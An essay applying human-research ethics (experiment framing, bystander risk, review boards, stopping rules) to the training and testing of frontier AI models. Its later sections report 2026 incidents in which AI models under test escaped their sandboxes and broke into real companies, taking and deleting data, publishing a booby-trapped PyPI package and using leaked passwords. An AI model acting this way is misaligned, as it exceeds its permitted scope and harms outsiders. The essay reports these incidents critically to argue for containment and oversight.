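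Linnet Taylor takes a much broader view in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Software companies used to release finished versions, but many now keep a product in permanent "beta" and watch people use it. Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case of this, an experiment on society with no formal way of considering harm. In Taylor's view, regulators make the problem worse when they leave safety to individual users, who are the subjects of the experiment. Taylor wants regulators to update the definition of experimentation because experiments are no longer limited to a single, visible group.

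After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller noted that an American academic would need a review board's approval to study the behavior of ten people, while OpenAI was gathering detailed personal data from over 100 million users with no such oversight. He also thought that users who signed up for ChatGPT had not given real informed consent, which would have required warnings about lost jobs, propaganda and risks to the whole species.

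Miller's complaint about inconsistency is fair, though the academic's study might be exempt. The legal argument is weaker. Miller suggested that OpenAI might be violating the federal rules if it had ever received federal research money, but the Common Rule applies to the *research* an agency supports, so a grant for one project doesn't bring a company's later products under it. The list of warnings also reveals a problem with consent, because a user can accept the risk of sharing private information but can't accept a risk to humanity on everyone else's behalf.

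### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) gives the most developed version of the argument. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its risks and benefits from that experience. Google's computerized glasses were experimental, but a bridge of a familiar design isn't. Nuclear power has become less experimental after decades of use, except for waste storage, which must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. By this definition, a new frontier model starts out experimental.

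Van de Poel begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, society may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel would introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, whereas the usual response is to try harder to predict the effects.

This amounts to an experiment on society, so it needs ethical limits. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent, but van de Poel gives three reasons why it won't work. It may be impossible to find everyone affected. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. And the information needed for informed consent may not exist yet. Van de Poel therefore starts from four general principles of bioethics, looks at how the Nuremberg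 Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule apply them, and works out sixteen conditions for new technologies.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.<br>2. Someone monitors the data and risks while respecting privacy.<br>3. Those in charge can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to.<br>4. They contain risks as far as is reasonably possible.<br>5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more.<br>6. The setup is flexible and avoids locking society in.<br>7. The experiment doesn't undermine resilience. |
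| Beneficence | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.<br>9. Responsibilities are clear, from setting up the experiment to stopping it. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed.<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment.<br>12. Subjects can influence how it is run.<br>13. Subjects can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit in particular.<br>15. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed.<br>16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

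The eleventh condition replaces individual consent with collective approval. The last five conditions are there to prevent a majority from using that approval to sacrifice a minority.

Van de Poel's first seven conditions keep much of the duty to minimize risk, but he drops most of the rules for weighing the risk that remains. He doesn't require a favorable balance of benefits and risks, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to calculate one. His eighth condition requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, so a technology could meet it even if its expected harms were much larger than its benefits. The Nuremberg Code's rule against expected death or disabling injury becomes part of the general duty to contain risks. The other conditions would limit the damage, but they set no maximum for the harm to any one person.

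Van de Poel intends the conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and accepts that stronger moral reasons can override them. This makes them flexible, but a developer under commercial pressure could easily find reasons to override the inconvenient ones. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which van de Poel co-wrote, makes the conditions more definite. For example, it recommends moving in stages from small controlled tests to field experiments when software only assists a teacher, and requires this once teachers hand over some of their oversight to the software.

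### Does "experiment" add anything?

The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued in several articles, including *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, that calling technologies experiments is pointless. Van de Poel restates the objection in his reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). The objection is that people would ask whether an experiment with a technology is ethically acceptable instead of whether the technology itself is, and it isn't obvious that this would bring them any closer to an answer.

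Van de Poel's 2015 article suggests that treating a release as an experiment changes the question from whether the technology is acceptable to whether the next step is. Nobody knows the effects of a new technology, so nobody can say whether it is acceptable. It is easier to judge a small, closely monitored and reversible step. Someone who thinks of a release as an experiment will also ask what exposing the next million people would reveal that exposing the first thousand didn't. A company that only asks whether its product is good enough to sell has no reason to ask this.

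Peterson is still right that the word "experiment" doesn't justify anything by itself. A regulator can require monitoring and gradual release without calling them parts of an experiment, and medical device makers already have to monitor their products after sale. It also isn't clear how well the social-experiment approach would work at scale. According to Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter in Peterson's ethics textbook, the United States formally assessed technologies in advance from 1972 to 1995, but nobody has tested the social-experiment approach in an institutional form.

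Other critics say that supporters of this view stretch the word "experiment" until it means nothing. If everything new is an experiment, a review board can't use the word to decide what to review. The word has a history of broad use. Van de Poel recounts that the philosopher John Dewey called the introduction of a policy a kind of experiment, and that the sociologist Albion Small thought all the world's laboratories together couldn't match the experiments going on in society.

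Kroes argues in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that introducing a technology into society isn't an experiment in the sense that natural and social scientists use. The problem, according to the article's subtitle, is control. In a laboratory, an experimenter decides what happens to whom and can keep other things constant. Van de Poel largely concedes this, accepting that a social experiment may have no clearly identifiable experimenter and that people learn from it by trial and error.

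This objection is strong against calling the spread of AI in general an experiment, since nobody is running it, but weaker when a single company offers a single model on its own computers. The company decides who gets access, can record what users do and can withdraw the model. If it gives the model to a random half of its users and compares them with the rest, it also has a control group.

### Tests and untested rollouts

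If a company switches all its users to a new version of its model that it thinks is better, hardly anybody will accuse it of experimenting on people, but some people will if it switches only half of them and compares the results. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer calls this the *A/B illusion*. People object to comparing A and B even when they would have accepted either one for everyone. Meyer and colleagues found this in studies published in 2019, using policies from several fields.

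Meyer concludes that an untested rollout is no better than a test and often worse. If a new version would seriously harm one user in 100,000, switching 100 million users to it would harm about 1,000 people, while a trial on one million would harm about ten and might reveal the problem. If companies faced strict rules only when they ran trials, they could avoid the rules by skipping trials and learning less about their products.

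Meyer first developed this argument in response to Facebook's study of emotional contagion. For a week in 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from certain users' feeds and some negative posts from others', and counted the emotional words these users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words. The results caused an outcry when they appeared in 2014. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mary Gray notes that Facebook manipulated the feeds of nearly 700,000 people without their knowledge or informed consent.

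Two of the study's three researchers had worked on it at Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the Common Rule. Mollen warns about this kind of gap, where researchers bound by research rules can use data from a company that isn't.

Meyer defends the study by arguing that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their moods, and that the study was a way to find out what those effects were. This is persuasive up to a point, but Facebook hid cheerful posts from some users to see whether they would become less cheerful, which is different from comparing two ordinary versions of its feed. Most of those users would probably have liked to be asked.

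The argument works less well for an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. Over several months, they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts sometimes posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, and some comments drew on guesses about the other person's age, sex and politics. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The advice wasn't binding. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

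Facebook's users would have had a filtered feed anyway, but the people on Reddit wouldn't have argued with these particular invented characters without the experiment. The experiment wasn't testing an existing practice, so Meyer's comparison doesn't excuse it. OpenAI had also used a safer method to test its models' persuasiveness. It took posts from the same forum and had human evaluators rate the models' replies, which were never posted there. This is less realistic than a live argument, but it might have answered much of the question without deceiving anyone.

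Meyer's argument is a good reason not to treat tests more strictly than rollouts. It doesn't follow that tests should be free of rules, since one could make the rules for rollouts stricter instead. Meyer also assumes that both options are acceptable, but a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone may also be too dangerous to release to half of all users.

### Where the description fits

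The main activities of a frontier developer resemble research to different degrees.

| Activity | Is learning the main aim? | Does it study particular people? | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study with paid participants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of two versions on live users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability test without participants | Yes | No | Usually |
| Training run | Partly | Mostly no | Usually |
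| Internal deployment | Partly | Sometimes | Usually |
| Release on the developer's computers | Partly | Sometimes, through logs | Usually |
| Release as downloadable files | Rarely | No | No |

The description fits best at the top of the table, where researchers deliberately expose people to something and measure the result. Capability tests and training runs resemble laboratory work, which can be dangerous even without human subjects. The description fits worst when a developer releases a model as downloadable files. Once others have copied the files, the developer can't monitor most uses or recall the model, so it has little of an experimenter's control. That loss of control also makes the release riskier, so a rule that applied only to activities resembling research would miss some of the most dangerous ones.

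Even if the rest of AI development is only analogous to research, the duty to minimize risk still applies. Someone who could achieve the same aim with less danger to others needs a reason for not doing so, whatever the aim is. But the analogy doesn't supply a fixed aim. Researchers write their objective into a protocol before they start, and a review board can ask which risks that objective requires. A developer without a protocol can describe its aim afterwards in whatever way makes the risks look necessary. Writing down a release's aim in advance, along with what would count as a reason to stop, would be useful even if nobody called the release research.

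The value of knowledge is harder to use as a justification for risk in AI development. In a trial, it can justify a risk to people who get nothing in return, because the trial's purpose is to produce that knowledge and its design makes this likely. A developer that calls a release an ordinary product launch can cite the product's benefits, but it can't also use the knowledge gained from the release to justify the risk. To use that justification, it should have to show, as a researcher would, that the release is a good way to learn and that no safer way would be adequate.

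## Risks to people outside the study

Most people a frontier model could hurt will never take part in a study of it, and many will never use it. Medical research can also harm *bystanders*, such as the partner of a volunteer whom researchers infect with a virus, who can catch it without ever having heard of the study. From 1975, the US government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study. These figures come from SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a set of recommendations from the committee that advises the Secretary of HHS on research with people.

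The Common Rule's approval criteria protect "subjects," and the regulation mentions other people in only a few places. Review boards must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others," and a separate part of the regulation requires them to consider risks to fetuses. A board may therefore hear about a bystander's injury after it happens, but no criterion clearly requires the board to prevent it. An informal review, *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, found that some other guidelines hardly consider bystanders, while others protect them more than they protect participants.

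### The long-range-effects clause

Under the Common Rule's second criterion, on weighing risks against benefits, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" among a study's risks. The regulation's example is a study's possible effects on public policy.

Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, explains the clause by separating two kinds of risk. *Process-related* risks, such as the partner's infection, come from carrying out the study, whatever it finds. *Outcome-related* risks come from the findings, as when a genetic study reveals something damaging about a family. The clause excludes outcome-related risks, even those to the subjects.

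This keeps the board's job manageable, since members presume that knowledge is good and don't have to predict how the world would use it. Hausman doubts the drafters believed that knowledge is always good, since humanity might be better off if scientists had never learned to make nuclear weapons. But a committee attached to one hospital or university doesn't represent the public and has no authority to make science policy. SACHRP gives a related reason, that long-range effects are speculative and depend on many other events.

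The clause, however, lets a board count the promise of new knowledge but not the harm its use might do, as Elisa Hurley points out in *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, published by PRIM&R, the research-ethics association she directed. Her example is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. Its designers used past spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients had spent less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A board reviewing the research behind such a tool could count better-targeted care as a benefit but not the biased care as a risk.

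For a frontier model, the effect of the clause depends on when the study ends. If the study is the training run, later misuse looks like an application of its results, and a board would have to ignore most of what people fear from the model, including cyberattacks, help with weapons and lost jobs. If the release is the experiment, as van de Poel would say, misuse during the release is a process-related risk that the board could count. A break-in that a model commits during a test is process-related on either view. The clause also refers to applying *knowledge*, which fits a published method better than a working model, because a criminal can use a model without understanding anything its developers learned. But a developer that wanted less scrutiny would still have a reason to say that its study ended before the release.

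### The Zika panel

Bystander risk became a practical problem in 2016, when researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers with Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. Franklin Miller and Anne Lyerly, who served on the panel that the US government asked to assess the idea, describe the panel's reasoning in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika*. Zika can cause a serious nerve disorder in adults, and there was no effective treatment. Infection during pregnancy can severely damage the fetus's brain. The virus can spread through sex and mosquitoes, and nobody knew how long an infected volunteer could pass it on.

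The panel thought that the risks to volunteers were similar to those of other early trials and that consent and careful precautions could justify them. The risk to bystanders was a bigger obstacle, because they generally couldn't know about it, protect themselves from it or consent to it. The panel therefore required researchers to reduce that risk to near zero, and researchers couldn't yet show that they could. The trial's value was also doubtful, because vaccine developers were already planning field trials and didn't intend to wait for its results. In February 2017 the panel concluded that such a trial could be ethical in principle but wasn't justified at the time.

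One investigator complained that the panel had "slammed the door on progress." Miller and Lyerly reply that the investigator was assuming the trial would have produced progress, which was the point in dispute. They also accept that the panel's verdict could change. As Zika outbreaks became rarer and less predictable, field trials became harder to run, which could make deliberate infection more valuable.

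Another panel member, Holly Fernandez Lynch, later questioned the near-zero standard at a workshop summarized in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). The Common Rule lets researchers study people without their consent if, among other things, the risk is minimal. A near-zero limit would therefore protect bystanders more than the Common Rule protects subjects who haven't consented, and Fernandez Lynch saw no reason for the difference. Negligence law is looser than both, since it lets people impose risks on others without their consent as long as they behave reasonably, given the value of the activity, the safer alternatives and other people's ability to protect themselves. Which comparison is right depends on whether research risks are special. In 2020, a group that included Fernandez Lynch set a more flexible standard for COVID-19 challenge trials. Researchers had to minimize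 risks to bystanders, keep them below an upper limit and show that they were reasonable in relation to the trial's social value.

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Contentious risks demand a new approach*, drew on their experience on the Zika panel to propose a new kind of review. Shah complained that under the existing system "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. According to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, funding agencies would keep a national list of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives. The agencies would watch for proposals that put bystanders at substantial risk with no way to protect themselves, or that had contentious risks and a value that depended heavily on circumstances. A small group from the list would then assess the proposal and publish its opinion.

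### Whose job it is

In March 2022, SACHRP recommended that review boards identify risks to bystanders and try to minimize them, relying on specialist committees, such as those for radiation or biological safety, where these exist. It said boards should consider only risks greater than those of daily life, and should look at how probable, severe and foreseeable a harm is and how directly it follows from the research.

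This last feature, *causal proximity*, is the main reason the task stays small. If a subject infects a relative, the infection is a direct result of the study. If the relative then takes an unusual drug for the infection and has a toxic reaction, SACHRP treats the reaction as too remote to count. Similarly, a board should consider that a study of aggression in young offenders' brothers could directly stigmatize their families, but not that politicians might use the findings to justify putting such families under surveillance.

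A harm can be direct in SACHRP's sense even if it depends on somebody's choice. For example, people in HIV-prevention studies sometimes overestimate how well the study protects them and take more sexual risks, and SACHRP wants boards to consider the danger to their partners. By the same reasoning, a board could consider the victims of a fraud that a chatbot's users were likely to commit. But SACHRP says a foreseeable harm is remote if it depends on a chain of events. The worst outcomes people fear from AI usually involve long chains, so excluding remote harms would remove some of the largest risks from review. Remote harms are harder to predict, which is a reason to give them less weight, but they aren't less severe if they happen.

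Hausman opposes making review boards responsible for protecting bystanders, though not because bystanders matter less. He argues that boards can't make general policy, and that they review only research on people, while work on plants, animals or nanotechnology can also endanger the public. A board that protects bystanders may also have to protect its own subjects less. And its members might apply the same standard to risks that subjects have understood and accepted as to risks that bystanders can't escape.

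Doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient to keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board considered only the risk to the patient, and only after it was assured that other parties knew about the danger to the public. Hausman thinks the board was right to stick to its role, but this is acceptable only if one of those other parties had the power to stop the transplant. At the 2021 workshop, Hausman still doubted that boards would handle bystander risk well, but asked what other institution could do it.

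### Must everyone at risk consent?

Subjects and bystanders are moral equals, so if a subject may refuse a risk, it seems a bystander should be able to refuse it too. Macer, who wrote about releasing genetically modified insects, held that researchers should get the consent of anyone the insects might affect, even if the law doesn't require it.

Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, considers what would happen if outsiders had the same rights as research subjects. A subject can refuse for any reason, however small the risk, and can withdraw at any time. Nearly every trial affects outsiders in some way, if only by making it harder to park near the clinic, so a single neighbor who objected could stop a cancer trial.

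Even if research ought to be harder, Steel has an example that challenges the view that everyone put at risk must consent. If driving slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, staying home slightly raises the risk that your floor will collapse on the neighbor below, and you have to do one or the other, then the pedestrian and the neighbor can't both have a veto. People therefore don't have a general right to refuse risks, though they may still have a right to refuse some. A volunteer's partner who faces a serious risk of infection has a much better claim to be asked than a stranger does, and researchers can usually find the partner. But asking may reveal that the volunteer is in the study, and it isn't obvious that one adult should be able to stop another from enrolling.

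Walen (2020) argues in *Using, risking, and consent* that researchers use their subjects as a means to the study's goal, but put bystanders at risk without using them. Researchers therefore normally need subjects' consent before exposing them to substantial risks. For example, a vaccine trial can't proceed without volunteers, but it would go just as well if the volunteers' neighbors were away. Walen concludes that researchers less often need consent from bystanders than from subjects, even when the risks are similar.

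Nuclear testing is a hard case for this view. Nir Eyal, who moderated part of the 2021 workshop, mentioned that weapons tests had exposed nearly 125,000 residents of French Polynesia to excessive radiation. The scientists didn't need the residents, and the bombs would have worked equally well over an empty ocean, but anyone who became ill was harmed all the same. Walen can still condemn the tests, since the claim is only that consent is *more often* unnecessary, but the objection would have to rest on something else, such as the size of the risk. In *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, Eyal warns that Kantians have several reasons to play down risks to bystanders. They tend to condemn side effects less than harms that someone uses as a means, and many worry less about small risks spread over many unidentified people than about large risks to a few known ones. Utilitarians count the total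 harm in both cases.

Hausman draws almost the opposite lesson from the difference between subjects and bystanders. Subjects usually know about the risk, have agreed to it and may get something in return. Bystanders often have none of these protections, so Hausman thinks they need stricter protection of other kinds. This is compatible with Walen's view. Researchers may not need a bystander's consent, but if they don't, the limits on the risk have to give bystanders the protection that consent gives subjects.

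Eyal has also argued that thinking about bystanders casts doubt on whether there is any upper limit on the risk to participants. One way to develop the idea is to imagine a trial that could end a deadly pandemic but would put its clinic's neighbors at some risk. Many people would accept a larger risk to the neighbors if the trial would save a million lives than if it would save a thousand. If there is no fixed limit on the risk to neighbors, who never consented, it is strange to impose one on the risk to volunteers, who did. A defender of the individual risk ceiling can respond by setting a ceiling for bystanders too, probably a lower one. But then the defender has to say that a trial exceeding that ceiling would be wrong even if far more people would die without it.

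### Harm to groups

Some research harms people who belong to the same group as its participants. Daniel Nelson described a case at the workshop in which researchers took genetic samples from members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona, and later studies of the samples risked stigmatizing the whole tribe. AI research can do similar harm, because a model trained on data from some members of a group can lead to worse decisions about all its members.

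Carolyn Chapman and colleagues proposed that boards systematically consider such harms and that researchers describe them to prospective participants. They also wanted regulators to consider the interests of groups when revisiting the rules on when researchers may skip consent. Their article appeared online in 2023 and in print in early 2025, with 15 commentaries. Chapman wrote in a reply, *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), that the main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, should be done.

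*Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) shares the concern but rejects the solution. Review boards already have too much work and too little training, and there is still no strong evidence that complying with them protects even participants. The group at risk can also be hard to identify, because data analysis can create groups that nobody recognized before. Telling people about group harm on a consent form doesn't let them avoid it. If you refuse to join a study that might stigmatize your ethnic group, but enough other members agree, you bear the same risk as if you had joined.

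That last argument is a strong reason not to rely on consent, but it isn't a reason to keep boards from considering group harm, since a board can require changes that protect everyone in the group. The complaint about overwork is a better argument against board review, though it could also be a reason to give boards more staff. Waeiss and colleagues would instead make researchers themselves responsible and have their peers coach them. The paper's main example is a program that Levi and Magnus, two of its four authors, helped create.

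### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which was set up to cover risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Stanford's existing review board examined risks to human subjects and usually declined to review AI projects that had none. A large AI institute at the university gave the ESR its power by releasing grants only after researchers had completed the review.

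The review had four steps:

1. Researchers submitted a statement with their grant proposal. It described the project's risks to society, general principles for reducing them and how the project's design would apply those principles.
2. The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund on their merits and passed them to the ESR.
3. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal, scored their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The full panel discussed the most worrying cases.
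4. The panel either recommended funding or asked the researchers to respond, for as many rounds as necessary. The institute made the final decision.

In early versions, researchers tended to name a risk and argue it was unlikely, so the organizers began to require a plan for reducing each risk. This requirement is close to the duty to minimize risk, which a researcher can't meet just by saying the risk is small.

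The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 smaller ones (29%), and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those the panel had asked for a response, the figure was 67%. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the review again.

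The changes varied in strength. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them for use with a teacher in the room, which made them less suited to replacing teachers. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work faced a harder problem, since employers might use the sensors to spy on staff. After two rounds, the team promised to explain its design's privacy features in every paper. That might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without those features.

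Researchers in the survey found the review tolerable and often useful, but the survey can't show whether the review prevented any harm. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied for the grants partly because of the review. Waeiss and colleagues also admit that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of professors' time and could turn into box-ticking. A company that pays for its own models has no outside funder to impose such a review, but it could require its staff to pass one before they get computing time.

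### Sorting the people a frontier model puts at risk

If a review board treated a frontier release as a study, it could sort the people at risk as follows:

| People at risk | Category | Can each person consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Users whom the developer studies | Subjects | Yes, to risks to themselves |
| Other users | Bystanders | Partly, by choosing to use the model |
| Non-users harmed by misuse | Bystanders if the harm is direct enough; otherwise neither | Rarely |
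| Everyone exposed to a catastrophe | Neither, on narrow definitions | No |

The lower rows depend on how widely one defines a bystander. At the workshop, Jonathan Kimmelman limited bystander risk to identifiable people or groups whom the research activities harm directly. David Resnik agreed about identifiability and thought that protecting people nobody can identify starts to look like making policy for the general public. Seema Shah objected that a subject's behavior can endanger strangers whom nobody could name in advance. Shah seems right, because a person injured by a model's misuse is injured just as much whether or not anyone could have identified them beforehand. But Resnik's point fits a global catastrophe well, because the group at risk is the entire public, and decisions about risks to the public are political.

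Nobody could get consent from every member of this group, which includes young children and people not yet born, and any refusal would be the kind of veto that van de Poel warned about. The developer couldn't exclude those who refused, because they would face the catastrophe along with everyone else. Canceling a study can also shift risk onto people its results would have helped, as Jonathan Herington pointed out at the workshop, and the same could be true of canceling a model that would speed up medical research.

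One substitute for consent is a strict limit on risk, like the Zika panel's. But as the Royal Statistical Society's working party noted about drug trials, limiting each person's risk doesn't limit the total harm. If a release gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-10-million chance of death, most people would call the individual risk near zero, and SACHRP's threshold would let a review board ignore it, but the expected number of deaths is 800. A limit for people outside the study therefore has to apply to the total risk as well.

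Others have proposed collective permission. Hausman wants representative institutions to decide which risks research may impose on the public, and Herington would let individuals veto certain kinds of risk, perhaps including those that undermine their equal citizenship. Steel argues that researchers who obey the law already have permission, because democratic communities give it through their laws. Requiring a separate vote on each project would imply that governments also lack authority over traffic, zoning and clean air.

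Steel's argument is plausible for a local vaccine trial, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model would also affect people in other countries. American law can't give permission on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. Steel discusses communities that no legitimate government represents, and compares them to an unconscious patient with no family. Doctors may treat such a patient without permission if waiting would do harm and almost anyone would want the treatment. For the same reason, Steel would allow researchers to study cheap cooling coatings for houses in a country whose government can't speak for the residents. But if researchers are unsure whether a fair democratic process would approve their work, Steel counts this strongly against going ahead. People disagree deeply about whether the benefits of more capable AI are worth a risk of catastrophe,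 so it would be hard for a developer to claim that everyone outside its country would have agreed.

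## Minimizing risk in training and testing frontier models

Most of the people a frontier model endangers can't refuse the risk, so they depend on the developer to keep it small. The developer determines much of that risk when it decides how to train and test the model. A review board would therefore want a protocol before the work began, explaining what the developer hopes to learn, how it plans to learn it, and why a safer method wouldn't be enough.

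### A protocol for a training program

The protocol needs a narrower question than how to build a better model, because that goal would excuse almost any risk. For example, a developer might want to know whether a training method that worked on small models also works at 100 times the scale, and whether its safeguards still work on the resulting model. The board could then assess each part of the program separately, as the net-risk test does with a trial, and ask whether the developer could answer the same question with a smaller model, an isolated environment or a slower schedule.

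| Component | What it could answer | Safer ways to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Does the method work at this scale? | Smaller runs first, with written predictions; pauses to test the half-trained model |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Can the model break into computers or help make a weapon? | A sealed network with invented targets; an automatic stop if the model gets out |
| Internal deployment | Is the model reliable on the company's own work? | Few users and few permissions at first; live monitoring |
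| Using the model to build its successor | How much does it speed up research, and can staff still check the results? | A waiting period; a small trial project; an older model for the rest |

The training run is the hardest part to shrink, because a developer can always frame its research question so that answering it requires the largest model. But many decisions within a run involve smaller questions.

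Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had some early training tasks for Claude Mythos 5 that the model couldn't complete legitimately and that rewarded it for accepting failure. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and they had little evidence that the tasks helped. The company trained one version with the tasks and a second without them, which also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the second version scored slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended, but employees found it much more usable, so it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

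A review board would have noticed that one version had both the tasks removed and a new penalty added, so the comparison couldn't show which change had made the model more usable. It would also have asked whether Anthropic could test the tasks on a smaller model first. That might not have worked if small models don't get lazy in the same way, but trying it would have taken fairly little compute.

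A slower schedule is sometimes the simplest precaution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Researchers can investigate the same question with the same run six weeks later, so under the research standard the risk of starting early needs some other justification.

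### The four break-ins

Dangerous-capability tests are easier to judge because one set of failures is unusually well documented. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a practice network to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the model it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing.

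In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it got stuck on its assigned target. Mythos 5 wasn't stuck, but it saw a way to reach the flag that ran through the real internet:

- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four separate runs, couldn't find the flag on its assigned target. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data from it. In the worst run it also deleted records.
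- **Claude Mythos 5** read in the exercise that people at a fictional company would install a Python package that didn't exist yet. It published a booby-trapped package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. One of them leaked a security company's passwords, which the model used to enter that company's database.
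- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work. After that it broke into an outsider's machine, and it read one person's private information there.

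Everyone harmed was a bystander, including the companies, several hundred people whose records were in the first company's database, and the owners of the 15 machines. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, which was lucky. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they could hardly have protected themselves.

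Disconnecting the practice network from the internet, as everyone had intended, would have removed this risk without harming the study. The exercise was supposed to measure whether a model could capture a flag on a closed network, and an attack on an unrelated company doesn't measure that. In the TGN1412 trial, dosing one man first would have taken more time. The precaution here only required somebody to try connecting to the internet from each machine before the test began.

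The written plan was fine, but the fault lay in carrying it out. A board that read "the environment has no internet access" would have approved the plan and prevented nothing. To be useful, the protocol would have had to specify who checks the connection, when, and what happens if two companies each think the other has checked it.

Instructions are a weaker precaution than physically disconnecting a model from the internet. Anthropic suggested in July that the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. It later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the scope added. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

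### Harder cases

Other developers have had similar incidents. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) describes one, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

OpenAI's case shows the limits of isolation. Its models escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) identifies them as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. Checking the connections beforehand wouldn't have revealed an unknown flaw, but a board could still have required a second barrier, or a weaker model for the first trial of a new environment. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that OpenAI later described a two-week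 pause in training after the hack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given it internet access. If a test is meant to show what a model does on the real internet, disconnecting the model changes what the test measures. The board would have to ask how much a realistic simulation could show, and whether the model could have had access to a few consenting sites instead of the whole internet.

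The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Developers run these tests without the filters that block hacking in the released product, because they want to know what the underlying model can do. This risk seems necessary. But as Anthropic acknowledges, testing without the filters is safe only if the test is properly contained, so removing one protection makes the others more important.

### Monitoring and stopping rules

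A clinical trial usually has someone watching the data and a *stopping rule*, which states in advance what result will end the trial.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first found suspicious transcripts, and identified three of the incidents by the next day. That response was quick, but the earliest of those three incidents dated from April, and the fourth, which the first search missed, had happened in January. The company started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and until then nobody had been reviewing the test transcripts.

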